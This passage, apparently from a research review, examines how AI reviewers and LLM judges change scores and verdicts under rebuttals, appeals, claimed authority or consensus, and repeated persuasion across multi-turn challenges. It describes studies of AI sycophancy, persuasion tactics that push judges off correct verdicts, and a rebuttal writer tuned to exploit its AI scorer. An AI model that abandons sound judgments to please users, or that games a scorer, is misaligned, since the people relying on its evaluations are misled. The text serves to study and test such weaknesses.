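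The comparison can't show that AI reviewers are about four times as pliable as people, mainly because the two groups received different messages. The human reviewers read real rebuttals, many of which contained new results, and some authors sent none. The models always received a reply, but it never contained any evidence. This makes the models look worse, since they changed their scores more often with less reason to. But nobody has sent ICLR's reviewers rebuttals without evidence, so how often they would have raised their scores is unknown.

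The AI reviewers could probably also add half a point, whereas ICLR's coarse scale ruled out small changes. If they had given only whole numbers, an average rise of 0.42 over 100 papers would have had a confidence interval at least 0.19 points wide, but the published one is 0.13 wide. Lu found at EMNLP 2025 that human reviewers also make smaller changes when the scale allows them. A finer scale could therefore explain much of the difference in the size of the changes, but it doesn't explain the difference in how often they happened, since 70% of the EMNLP scores didn't change.

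The two groups also reviewed different papers. Three-quarters of Wang and colleagues' papers had been accepted, while ICLR accepts about 30%. The rise was similar in every category, so the difference in papers probably matters less for the models than it would for people, who might give a strong paper the benefit of the doubt. A fair comparison would give human and AI reviewers the same papers, the same scale and the same empty replies. It would require partly deceiving the human reviewers, as the anchoring trial with the frozen figure did.

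### Single challenges to factual answers

Researchers had tried simpler versions of this test on questions with known answers. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues (2023) gave ten language models classification tasks and then challenged each answer with a message such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. SycEval, by Fanous and colleagues (2025), challenged models on mathematics and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, but only 14.66% of cases went from right to wrong, and about three-quarters of the changes were corrections. Wang and colleagues cite the 58.19% figure as a reason to expect trouble in rebuttals. These experiments showed that a bare challenge can change a model's answer, but their rates don't carry over to scores for papers, because a model can raise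 a score by half a point without reversing its verdict.

### Appeals against grades from a language model

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey. In autumn 2024, language models marked about 850 quizzes and exams from the class of 102 students. Students who disagreed with a grade could explain why on a form. The teachers then gave the objection to a language model, together with the question, the marking guide, the student's answer and the original assessment.

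Of 185 appeals, 137 (74%) changed the grade. The average grade across all appealed papers rose from 21.59 to 34.37 out of 100, which works out at about 17 points per changed grade. Quizzes gained the most, an average of 14.84 points, compared with 5.70 for the midterm exam and 7.48 for the final. Aytutuldu and colleagues suggest this is because a quiz usually has only one question, so one marking error can ruin the whole grade.

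As with appeals to human examiners, the success rate alone doesn't show that the model gives in to anyone who complains, or that three-quarters of its original grades were wrong. Students appealed only about a fifth of the papers, presumably those where they thought they had a case. Some complained of getting no marks for a partly correct answer, which is the kind of mistake an appeal should fix.

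Chance would also have helped the students. When a model's marks vary from run to run, some papers get unluckily low marks, and the students who wrote those papers are likely to appeal. Marking the papers again would raise their average mark even if the model never read the appeals. Because the model did read the appeals, some of the increase may have come from the students' insistence. The study had no control group to separate these causes.

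To test whether an AI grader responds to the evidence in an appeal or just to the appeal itself, a course could have it re-mark papers with a well-founded appeal, an empty one or none. To find out whether the new grades are better, teachers would also have to mark the papers without knowing which ones had been appealed. More than one teacher should mark each paper, because human graders can disagree. When two of them marked the same exam question on 30 papers, one gave an average of 6.80 out of 15 and the other 9.00.

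## Testing whether better-supported arguments move the judge more

Wang and colleagues sent their AI reviewers only empty rebuttals. Nobody seems to have published a test that sends the same AI reviewer stronger and weaker replies to the same review. The closest experiments use questions with known answers. They show that models respond to reasoning, but almost as much when it supports a wrong answer as when it supports a right one.

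### The same dispute with more and less reasoning

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight language models 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, covering everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects. The models, which include GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Kim and Khashabi then found questions that two models had answered differently, and used one model's reasoning to challenge the other's answer. They chose the cases so that the first answer was right about half the time and the challenge argued for the right answer the rest of the time. Each wrong argument came from a model's ordinary attempt at the question, not from an attempt to deceive.

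The fullest challenge contained all of the other model's reasoning, a shorter one left out half the sentences, and the shortest gave only the answer. All three asked the model to consider its earlier analysis and reply with a single letter. Kim and Khashabi also tried informal messages like those a user might type. Finally, in a new conversation, they showed the model both arguments side by side, with no user objecting, and asked which was correct. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the challenger's answer, averaged over the eight models.

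| Challenge | All cases | First answer wrong | First answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 56.1% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Half the reasoning | 43.3% | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| Answer only | 24.1% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 53.8% | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| A brief objection that names no answer | 48.6% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 92.9% | 75.7% |
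| Both arguments side by side | 43.6% | 55.7% | 31.1% |

In every row, the models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, but the challenger's reasoning contributed little to that difference. When the challenger gave only an answer, the models were already 15 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, probably because they had been less settled on the answers they got wrong. Adding full reasoning raised adoption of the challenger's answer by 35 points when it was right and 29 points when it was wrong, which widened the gap only to 21 points.

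Even with a gap of 21 points, challenges can still make a judge that is usually right less accurate. By Lee's break-even rule, challenges with full reasoning raise accuracy only if fewer than about 60% of the disputed answers were initially right. If 80% had been right, the same rates would have cut accuracy from 80% to about 57%.

### Quality, length and assertiveness

Better arguments succeeded more often. Kim and Khashabi took 319 of the disputes with full reasoning and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score both arguments out of 25 for clarity, plausibility, logic, evidence and depth. On average, successful challenges scored 0.89 points higher than the argument they opposed, and failed ones scored 2.58 points lower. The difference between the two groups is about half a standard deviation, which means that if one successful and one failed challenge were picked at random, the successful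 one would have the better score relative to its opponent about 64% of the time.

This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect which answer was right. Gemini could have scored arguments for right answers more highly, and the models adopted right answers more often anyway. Length could also explain the effect of reasoning. Removing half the sentences made a challenge both shorter and less complete, and Kim and Khashabi didn't measure the effect of length separately. They cite earlier studies that found language models prefer longer answers even when the quality is similar. A cleaner test would compare two arguments of equal length, one of which has a faulty step.

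Assertiveness seems to have had the largest effect. "The answer should be C" contains no more information than the answer-only challenge, yet it succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1%. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because only the answer-only challenge included an instruction to consider the earlier analysis. The assertion also sounds like a correction from someone with the answer key, which would be a fair reason for the model to change its answer. In a rebuttal test, the instructions around the author's message should be identical in every arm.

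The side-by-side comparison produced the widest gap between corrective and corrupting changes, at 24.6 points. Five of the eight models adopted the challenger's answer significantly less often in this format than when a user presented the full reasoning, while GPT-4o mini adopted it more often. Kim and Khashabi conclude that the conversation itself makes models easier to sway. However, the side-by-side prompt also asked the model to analyse both arguments before answering, while the conversational prompt asked only for a letter. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering, which Lee found to matter in a similar test.

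A message may sway a model even if it only appears to give a reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, challenged correct answers by claiming, for example, that an option must be correct "because the wording rules out the other choices", without saying which wording or why. The small open model Qwen 2.5 7B gave up 72% of its answers after such messages, compared with 38% when the user pushed back without a reason. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 90% and 85%. Human readers can also miss gaps in an argument, as the Nijmegen students did with the oral exam. A rebuttal test should therefore include a reply that sounds reasoned but contains nothing the judge could check.

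### Overweighted evidence or approval-seeking

Shapira and colleagues propose that models are sycophantic on factual questions when they give a user's unsupported word too much weight. In their account, models revise their answers in response to whatever information appears in the prompt, which is generally useful but can lead to this error. The more common explanation of sycophancy is that training rewards models for pleasing users.

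One experiment used questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, varying only who endorsed it. The models followed a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool much more often than they followed the user. When the user and an apparently credible source backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers mostly switched to the source's option. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 90% rather than 50% or 20%.

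Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose a model answering a ten-option question gives its own answer a 90% chance of being right and one rival option 5%, and a source that is right 90% of the time then names the rival. If the source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong options, it is 81 times as likely to name the rival when the rival is right as when the model's own answer is right. The model should now favour the rival by 4.5 to 1. The true ratio in this experiment would be lower, because Shapira and colleagues picked the wrong option that another model had found most plausible, and a mistaken source would probably name that option more often than the others. Even so, a model can be justified in following a very reliable source to a wrong answer.

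Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were adjusting their answers for an audience. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the answer and could respond, and another said that only a private grader would see it. Both said that only factual correctness counted. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both versions. That result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers added a small game to check whether the models could use the information about the audience when it affected the best choice. In the game, one choice earned points only if the user received the reply, while the other earned a fixed number regardless.

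Approval-seeking remains a possible explanation. Training could have left a model with a habit of agreeing even when no user will see the reply. The models also followed the user more often than an unnamed third party who offered no more support, which fits approval-seeking better than a general tendency to defer. Still, the evidence suggests that deference to users comes partly from such a general tendency, and that hiding the reply from the user would do little to reduce it.

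The two accounts imply different results for an AI judge. If the judge defers because of a tendency to please the user, it should defer less when the rebuttal is presented as a third party's document. If it gives assertions too much weight, that change would help less, and a rebuttal that cites an impressive authority could mislead it more than one that pleads. An evaluator can test both accounts by presenting the same rebuttal as a message from the user, a document from the author and a comment from an independent expert.

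#### Two models that look very different

Shapira and colleagues then mixed in questions that the models had first got wrong, so that in half of the new set the user or a credible source endorsed the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the credible source's 98% of the time.

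A model that followed the source only when it was right would have adopted its answer 50% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the source's wrong claims. Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time, so it accepted at most 54% of the right ones. An evaluator who looked only at how the models respond to users would rank Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5 and miss that Opus 5 avoided many bad revisions partly by refusing good ones.

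Some models may be less likely than others to change their first answers, which would lower both rates even if the two were otherwise unrelated. To check this, Shapira and colleagues compared each model with itself, before and after telling it not to be overly agreeable. The instructions mentioned only the user, but where they reduced deference to the user, they also tended to reduce updating on the credible source.

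#### Deleting the weights behind sycophancy

The pruning test asks whether both kinds of updating depend on the same parts of a model. Shapira and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because it requires access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given up a right answer after a user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. They then estimated how much deleting each weight would suppress those replies:

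predicted change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here w is the weight, and ℓ is the loss, which rises as the sycophantic reply becomes less likely. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so multiplying it by −w approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A large positive result indicates that the weight supports sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 others with the largest results to zero.

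On new questions, pruning cut the share of answers that Llama abandoned in response to a user, from 57% to 38%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made no difference. The pruned model's scores on reading, knowledge and programming tests stayed close to the original model's.

Pruning also weakened useful corrections, although none of the examples used to choose the weights had involved an outside source. Before pruning, a reliable source that named the right answer shifted Llama toward it by 6.14 in log-odds, enough to raise an option's probability from 5% to 96%. After pruning, the shift was 2.86, which would raise the same option only to 48%. Qwen's shift fell by about a quarter.

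Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources and no user opinion. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights, while a selection based on recalling facts shared about 1%. The two kinds of updating therefore seem to use partly the same mechanism. It may be possible to reduce one without losing the other, though this method did not do so.

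The result may not apply to reviewing. Assessing a paper is more like giving feedback on mathematical answers, arguments and poems than like choosing an option, and pruning did not, on average, make either model's feedback less positive. Shapira and colleagues suggest that "sycophancy" may cover several distinct behaviours. If so, an AI judge could stick to its answers on factual questions and still be too generous about someone's work.

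#### Reliability is not argument quality

These experiments mostly tested the effect of who supported an answer, not how well anyone argued for it. A sentence such as "a source with 90% accuracy says C" gives a model a reason to trust the source but no argument to examine. A model could respond perfectly to such labels and still be unable to tell a sound proof from a flawed one. In the human experiments on persuasion, a source's expertise mattered most to listeners with little at stake.

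A rebuttal's author is often anonymous, has no stated accuracy rate and has an obvious interest in a higher score, so the judge has to assess the argument rather than rely on its source. An AI judge that weighs sources well but arguments badly would be especially vulnerable to an author who writes that experts consider a requested baseline unnecessary.

### Predicting the scores that reviewers settled on

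Another way to test whether a model can assess rebuttals is to have it predict the scores human reviewers gave after reading them. *Position* (Wei, Holt and colleagues, 2026) tried this with OpenAI's o3 and reviews from ICLR 2025. They gave the model the paper, the initial review and its score, and the author's rebuttal, and asked for the final score. The prompts included between zero and three worked examples.

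On average, o3's predictions were 0.67 to 0.76 points away from the actual final scores. Wei and colleagues call this a reasonable baseline, but they don't report the average error from copying the initial score. In Kargaran and colleagues' counts for that conference, reviewers raised 23% of scores by about 1.7 points each and lowered about 1%. Always predicting no change would therefore have been wrong by about 0.4 points on average, or about 0.5 if the test included only reviews that authors had answered. On these figures, reading the rebuttal did not help o3, which would probably have done better by repeating the initial score.

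The test was also small, probably 79 reviews, since each reported average final score equals a whole number of points divided by 79. With that many reviews, the margin of error would be nearly 0.2 points either way, far wider than the published intervals, and the differences between zero and three examples could easily be due to chance. The prompt may also have hurt the model's performance, because its scale described a 6 as a weak reject and offered a 7, neither of which matches ICLR's scale.

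A model could predict score changes accurately without judging rebuttals well. Louis and colleagues found that the first review already contains much of the information about which scores will rise. A model could also predict human scores by learning human mistakes, such as a reluctance to raise very low scores. Wei and colleagues argue that the bigger obstacle is that the data rarely record why a reviewer changed a score. They suggest asking reviewers who change a score to name the sentence in the rebuttal or discussion that prompted the change. An evaluator could then delete that sentence and check whether this changes an AI judge's score.

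### Papers revised after an AI review

In some simulations, the AI reviewer sees an improved paper as well as a reply. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated peer review with the model DeepSeek-R1. The process included three reviewers, a simulated author's rebuttal, a second assessment and a summary by an area chair. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, used the reviews to rewrite papers that averaged below 6 out of 10, and the rewritten papers then went through the process again.

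The average score of 35 papers by human authors rose from 5.66 to 6.02. For 22 papers that a language model had written, it rose from 5.79 to 6.09. Both increases were statistically significant, but some of each would probably have occurred without any revision. As with the appealed exam grades, the low scorers probably included some unlucky papers. Their expected rise on a second review, called regression to the mean, depends on how reliable the scores are:

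expected second score = group average + reliability × (first score − group average)

Reliability is 1 if a second review would reproduce the differences between papers exactly, and 0 if those differences are pure chance. The 100 human-written papers averaged 5.94 in the first round, and the low-scoring ones averaged 5.66. If the reliability was 0.5, the low scorers would have risen to about 5.80 with no changes to the text, which accounts for 0.14 of their 0.36-point gain. Even with a reliability of 0, they would have risen only to 5.94, so regression to the mean can't explain the whole gain. The full set of machine-written papers averaged 6.21, and regression could explain the low scorers' whole gain there if the reliability was about 0.3 or lower. Li and colleagues don't appear to have scored the unrevised papers a second time, which would have shown how much of the gain was due to regression.

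The revised papers had some real improvements. Human annotators checked 230 problems that the reviews had raised in the 22 machine-written papers. They set aside 56 that no edit to the text could fix, and found improvements in 81 of the other 174. The revisions included no new experiments, so they were more like clarifying an argument than adding a missing baseline.

Better wording could also have raised the scores. When Li and colleagues had a model polish human papers without changing their content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 with 40% of the text polished. Those papers started below the average for human papers and rose to meet it, as regression to the mean would predict. But scores increased with the amount of polishing, which suggests that style also had some effect. To separate these effects, an evaluator could score each paper again unchanged, with only the wording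 polished, and with the substantive revision.

The simulation also suggests that AI reviewers may reward results that no experiment produced. To save time and money, Li and colleagues had the model that wrote the papers predict its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The AI reviewers still scored those papers higher than the human ones, at 6.21 against 5.94. In 15 pairs chosen for their large score differences, human annotators preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33% of the time. In the invented dispute about mislabelled pictures, an AI reviewer that can't distinguish predicted results from real ones may respond to the author's 81% and 74% whether or not she ran the baseline. The code or data behind a new result therefore has to be checked separately from whether the judge responds to it.

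### Rebuttals trained to persuade

Researchers have begun training language models to write authors' rebuttals. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) describes one such model, RebuttalAgent, which first builds a profile of the reviewer, including their attitude, expertise and main concern. It then chooses a strategy and writes a reply using relevant passages from the paper under review.

The training data came from real reviews and author responses, which GPT-4.1 split into more than 200,000 pairs of comments and replies. The researchers left out comments that asked for new experiments, so that the system would not learn to invent results. Larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, then wrote a profile, a strategy and an improved reply for 70,000 of the remaining comments. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to imitate these outputs. In a second stage, it generated several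 replies to each comment, a copy of the first-stage model graded them, and training favoured the replies with higher grades. The grades covered the quality of the reasoning, the reply's persuasiveness and clarity, and whether it avoided stock phrases.

To compare systems, He and colleagues trained a separate AI scorer, Rebuttal-RM, on about 102,000 scored replies. People had scored the replies from real authors whose reviewers later raised their papers' scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored the replies from language models. Rebuttal-RM rates attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, and it agreed with human ratings more closely than GPT-4.1 did. It gave RebuttalAgent an average of 9.42 out of 10, compared with 7.96 for the original Qwen3-8B and 9.21 for o3. Three experienced reviewers, who didn't know which system had written each reply, assessed replies to 100 comments and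 also rated RebuttalAgent above o3, by 9.57 to 9.26.

These scores show that people and models rate the replies highly, but not that the replies contain better arguments. The training data for both RebuttalAgent and its scorer included replies that GPT-4.1 had written or refined, so the scorer may give higher ratings partly because the style is familiar. "Constructiveness" includes commitments to improve the paper, although Gao and colleagues found that loose promises were typical of weak author responses. Nobody tested whether the replies made a reviewer raise a score, or whether a higher score would have been justified. However, the system can point to a passage that the reviewer overlooked, which would be a legitimate reason to change a score even without new results.

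Training on an AI scorer's ratings can make replies more attractive to the scorer but less convincing to people. He and colleagues trained another version using Rebuttal-RM's scores as the reward. Rebuttal-RM rated it 9.45, slightly above the standard version's 9.42, but the human reviewers rated it 8.96, well below the standard version's 9.57. The problem depends on the scorer, since a version trained on GPT-4.1's scores got 9.59 from the human reviewers. An author who can query a conference's AI judge could also optimize replies for the scorer, by redrafting until the score rises.

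Systems like RebuttalAgent could help test AI judges because they can make a weak case sound as good as possible. An expert would first sort a judge's criticisms into sound and mistaken ones. An evaluator could then write a plain reply to each criticism and have the system rewrite it using the same evidence. If the judge withdraws more criticisms of both kinds in response to the rewritten replies than to the plain ones, the evaluator has measured an advocacy effect.

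## Testing whether persistence alone changes the verdict

Most of the experiments so far gave the judge a single reply, but an author whose first reply fails can write again. In the invented dispute about mislabelled pictures, she might repeat that her evaluation is already comprehensive, or she might bring a new argument each time. Only the new arguments deserve much weight, so an evaluator has to test repetition and new arguments separately.

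### Ten challenges in a row

*Jagged Judges*, by Zhao, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta (2026), compared both kinds of persistence. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI judged texts from six datasets. They decided whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a statement was toxic, whether a machine had written a passage, and whether a chatbot had hedged or refused when asked about politics. The models gave both yes-or-no verdicts and ratings on a five-point scale, which made 14 judging tasks in all, none of them involving research papers.

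After each initial verdict, the researchers challenged the judge up to ten times in the same conversation, always arguing against that verdict. They used six kinds of pressure. For doubt, they asked the judge to reconsider without giving a reason. For a counterargument, they gave a reason for the opposite verdict. For claimed authority, they attributed such a reason to an expert, and for claimed consensus, they attributed three reasons to three reviewers who all disagreed with the judge. In the fifth kind, they rotated through these four in random order. In the sixth, another AI model acted as a persuader, reading the conversation and writing a new message each turn.

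A yes-or-no verdict counted as changed if it reversed, and a score on a five-point scale counted as changed if it moved by at least two points. The table shows the percentage of verdicts and scores that had changed after one challenge and after ten.

| Pressure | Yes-or-no, after 1 | Yes-or-no, after 10 | Five-point, after 1 | Five-point, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
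| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Claimed authority | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

Averaged over both scales, about 80% of verdicts were unchanged after ten rounds of doubt, counterargument or claimed authority, and few changed after the second round. The adaptive persuader changed about 20% of verdicts with its first message and kept changing more, eventually reaching about half.

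In the table, a counterargument had changed more verdicts than doubt after one message, as it should, but doubt had changed slightly more after ten. Persistence had removed the advantage of giving a reason. Repeating one argument word for word may make it look weak, while a bare request to reconsider leaves the judge free to think of its own objections. The result should concern anyone planning to use an AI judge, because a judge that seems to respond more to reasons than to doubt in a one-message test may not do so in a longer exchange.

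Every message from the persuader could contain a new argument, so its success doesn't show that persistence works by itself. Ten arguments in a single message might have changed verdicts just as often. To test this, an evaluator could collect the persuader's messages from one conversation and show them all at once to the same judge in a new conversation.

Zhao and colleagues also report a higher range, 62% to 91% depending on the task, which counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models reversed it. If each model had independently reversed half the verdicts, about 88% would have changed. The actual average across the tasks is about 73%, so the models tended to succeed on the same items. The figure of about half is more relevant to an author with one AI assistant.

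### Scores that drift

Doubt had changed only 0.5% of scores on the five-point scale after one message but 12.3% after ten. An evaluator who stopped after one message would have concluded that doubt barely affected the judges' scores. Zhao and colleagues describe five-point scores as drifting gradually, whereas yes-or-no verdicts tend to flip on the first turn or never. The yes-or-no pattern fits the counterargument, where the first message accounted for about four-fifths of the verdicts changed by the end. It fits doubt less well, since the share of changed verdicts nearly doubled after the first message.

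The counting rule ignored one-point changes, such as a move from 4 to 3, so some of the other 99.5% of scores may also have changed. The two-point change it required is half the length of a five-point scale, equivalent to five points on a scale from 0 to 10, so the rises of 0.42 and 0.65 points that Wang and colleagues found after a single empty rebuttal would hardly have registered. The rule probably also explains part of the gap between the two scales, because a judge that has become slightly less sure can lower a 4 to a 3 without being counted, but can only keep or reverse a yes-or-no verdict.

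The message of doubt also varied between tasks. On the four five-point tasks about safety and toxicity, it expressed only doubt, and between 10% and 14% of scores changed over ten turns. On the other three tasks, it also included a hint about whether the score should be higher or lower, and the rates were 13% for hedging, 27% for refusal and 45% for detecting machine-written text. The tasks differ in other ways, so the hint may not be the cause. But a rebuttal always carries a similar hint, because the author clearly wants a higher score.

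Small drifts in review scores matter most near the acceptance line. If repeated objections move our author's paper from a 5 to a 6, it crosses the line at ICLR, although Zhao and colleagues would have recorded no change on a comparable scale. An evaluator should therefore record the exact score after every turn and compare the average change with that in the rebuttal test's control arm, where the evaluator only asks the judge for its score again.

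*Jagged Judges* has no such comparison. Its tests of random variation used a new conversation each time, so they don't show how far scores would move if someone simply asked ten times in one conversation. On a coarse scale like ICLR's, a gradual shift in the judge's assessment could also leave the score unchanged for several turns and then appear as a jump.

The direction of the changes also matters because authors always push for leniency. On six of the seven five-point tasks, most changes went towards the more lenient verdict, while on the yes-or-no tasks they more often went towards the stricter one. This could reflect where the judges started, since a judge whose first scores are mostly strict has more scores that can move towards leniency. It is therefore too early to conclude that using a numerical score makes an AI judge easier to persuade.

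A middle option may also make drift easier. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 conversations on matters of opinion for five turns. The model ended in its starting position in only 31.5% of them. The most common shift between turns was from neutral to agreement. When users asked directly for an opinion, models typically declined to take a side at first, then gradually moved towards the user's.

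### Claiming that others agree

Claimed consensus was the most effective first message, changing 27% of verdicts when averaged over both scales. Its effect levelled off around the fourth turn. Averaged the same way, it was also more effective than the mixture on every dataset, even though the mixture included it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that opening with the claim and repeating it is more persuasive than mixing it with weaker messages.

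The claim of consensus came with three arguments, while the counterargument and the claim of authority each came with only one. The extra arguments may therefore explain some of the consensus claim's success. An evaluator could separate the effect of consensus from the effect of more arguments by sending the same three arguments twice, once as the author's own and once as the views of three reviewers.

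The judges could also reasonably revise their verdicts somewhat, since real agreement among three independent reviewers would be evidence. But they had no way to check whether the reviewers existed. An AI reviewer at a conference could often check a claim like this. If the author writes that the other reviewers consider the baseline unnecessary, the AI reviewer can find out whether they do by reading their reports. A useful test would give the judge those reports along with a false claim about them.

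An AI reviewer that sees other reviewers' new scores during a long discussion may change its own score because of them rather than because the author kept writing. To isolate the effect of persistence, the evaluator should keep the other reviews fixed while varying the author's messages.

### Do the changes mostly make verdicts worse?

Five of the six datasets come with answers that Zhao and colleagues treated as correct. Between 56% and 63% of the changes were corrupting under the first five kinds of pressure, and 70% were corrupting under the adaptive persuader. Only 3 of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure had significantly more corrective changes than corrupting ones. The researchers conclude that sycophancy consistently outweighs accurate reassessment.

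Pressure clearly did harm overall. Accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts falls when most changes are from right to wrong. Claimed consensus reversed 43.5% of these verdicts. If 60% of those reversals were from right to wrong, accuracy fell by about 9 points. By the same reasoning, the persuader lowered it by about 22 points.

It is harder to say whether the judges gave up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones, because *Jagged Judges* does not report how accurate they were before the pressure. If a judge is right 60% of the time and reverses its verdicts at random, 60% of the reversals will be corrupting. The paper's appendices include a judge with 60% accuracy, but only in an invented five-item example.

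The table shows what the published shares would imply at different assumed starting accuracies. Each entry is the rate at which judges abandoned wrong verdicts divided by the rate at which they abandoned right ones. A value of 1 means they were as likely to abandon a right verdict as a wrong one.

| Accuracy before the pressure | If 60% of changes were corrupting | If 70% were corrupting |
|---|---|---|
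| 50% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The judges would have been far better than random at choosing which verdicts to abandon if their accuracy was 80%, but worse than random if it was 50%. The researchers deliberately chose hard items, so an accuracy of 60% or 70% is plausible, and reversing verdicts indiscriminately could then produce either of the published figures.

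The rise from about 60% to 70% is more informative, because the judges and items were the same. Suppose 70 of 100 verdicts were right at first. If mild pressure reversed 12 right verdicts and 8 wrong ones, 60% of the changes would be corrupting, but the judge would have reversed a larger share of its wrong verdicts than of its right ones. If the persuader reversed 35 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones, 70% of the changes would be corrupting, and the judge would have reversed half of each. In this example, the judge is somewhat selective under mild pressure but not under strong pressure. A different starting accuracy would change the numbers but not the direction, so the persuader seems to have made the judges less selective.

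In an earlier experiment, Dutta and Moharir (2026, *Stability vs. Manipulability*) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two chatbot answers, then argued for the one the judge had rejected. The first choices matched human preferences 68% of the time. The judges reversed 45% of those matching choices and 54% of the others, so 64% of the reversals were harmful, meaning that the judge abandoned the answer people preferred. If the judges had reversed their choices at random, 68% of the reversals would have been harmful. The judges were therefore slightly better than random at deciding which choices to give up, but the challenges still reduced their agreement with people.

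### Which judges and which items are unstable

The judges were fairly consistent when nobody challenged them. Zhao and colleagues tested this by repeating each question exactly, adding random text to the prompt, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these tests, the noise floor was 2% to 9%, depending on the model.

Judges with a low noise floor sometimes changed many of their verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest noise floor, at 2%, but kept only 51% of its verdicts on average across the six kinds of pressure. Grok-4.1 Reasoning had the highest, changing almost 12% of its verdicts when the researchers merely repeated the question, yet it kept the most under pressure, at 81%. Random variation may account for a good part of the changes it did make under pressure. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each kept about 80%, and GPT-5 kept the fewest, at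 42%.

Grok-4.1 Reasoning and the two Gemini models were also the only judges that reasoned before answering, because the researchers used default settings, which left reasoning off for the others. The version of Grok-4.1 without reasoning kept 65% of its verdicts, 16 percentage points fewer than the reasoning version. Reasoning may therefore explain much of what looks like a difference between companies. Lee found a related pattern when challenging answers to factual questions. When Qwen3-4B reached its length limit before finishing its reply, it abandoned 39% of its right answers, compared with 12% when it finished. Harder questions probably led to longer replies, though, so the cut-off may not have caused the whole difference.

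How often a model kept its verdict depended as much on the task as on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 83% of its five-point verdicts about safety in one dataset but only 13% of its yes-or-no verdicts about hedging. The kinds of pressure most likely to change a model's verdict were usually similar across datasets, but its overall rate of change was not. A conference therefore can't use a figure from safety judging and needs to test its own judge on papers. It also needs to use a current model for the test, since all nine models here have newer successors.

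#### Agreement among judges as a warning sign

An evaluator can partly predict which verdicts will change before challenging any of them. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of the nine models gave the majority verdict on each item. The smaller the majority, the more often verdicts on that item changed under pressure. The rank correlation averaged 0.59 in absolute value, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect). How consistently one judge answered the same question when asked repeatedly was a weaker predictor, at 0.42. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, challenges reversed 43% of choices when the two judges had initially agreed and 75% when they had not, but the 75% figure comes from only 17 pairs.

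For papers, this suggests getting scores from several different models before the rebuttal and treating a wide spread as a warning. Close agreement offers only limited reassurance, because AI reviewers often make the same errors. Some changes on disputed items may also be improvements, as when a judge gives up a verdict that most other judges initially rejected.

#### Hard items and the missing humans

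The researchers favoured borderline items because verdicts on easy ones would rarely change. To check the effect of this choice, they repeated one yes-or-no safety task on a random sample. Reversal rates under the first five kinds of pressure fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 12% and 20%. The share of verdicts that at least one persuader reversed was almost the same, 70.3% against 69.7%. Nobody has tested this pattern on a five-point scale, but if it holds for papers, clear cases offer some protection against an author who keeps repeating an objection and very little against a resourceful one.

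Zhao and colleagues did not put people through the same ten turns, so their study can't show that AI judges yield more than human ones would. It does show that both struggle with the same items. In that safety dataset, AI judges faced with claimed consensus reversed 37% of their yes-or-no verdicts on items where human annotators had disagreed and 27% where the annotators had been unanimous. People also respond to repetition in persuasion experiments, particularly when they have little at stake. A fair comparison would give human reviewers the same messages from the same author over the same number of turns.

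### Longer conversations

Ten turns is far longer than a typical exchange at ICLR, where authors and reviewers average about two, but an author with an AI assistant could easily send more. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who held either a false factual belief or a stereotype. The conversations ran for up to 25 turns, and the researchers recorded when the model under test endorsed the user's view.

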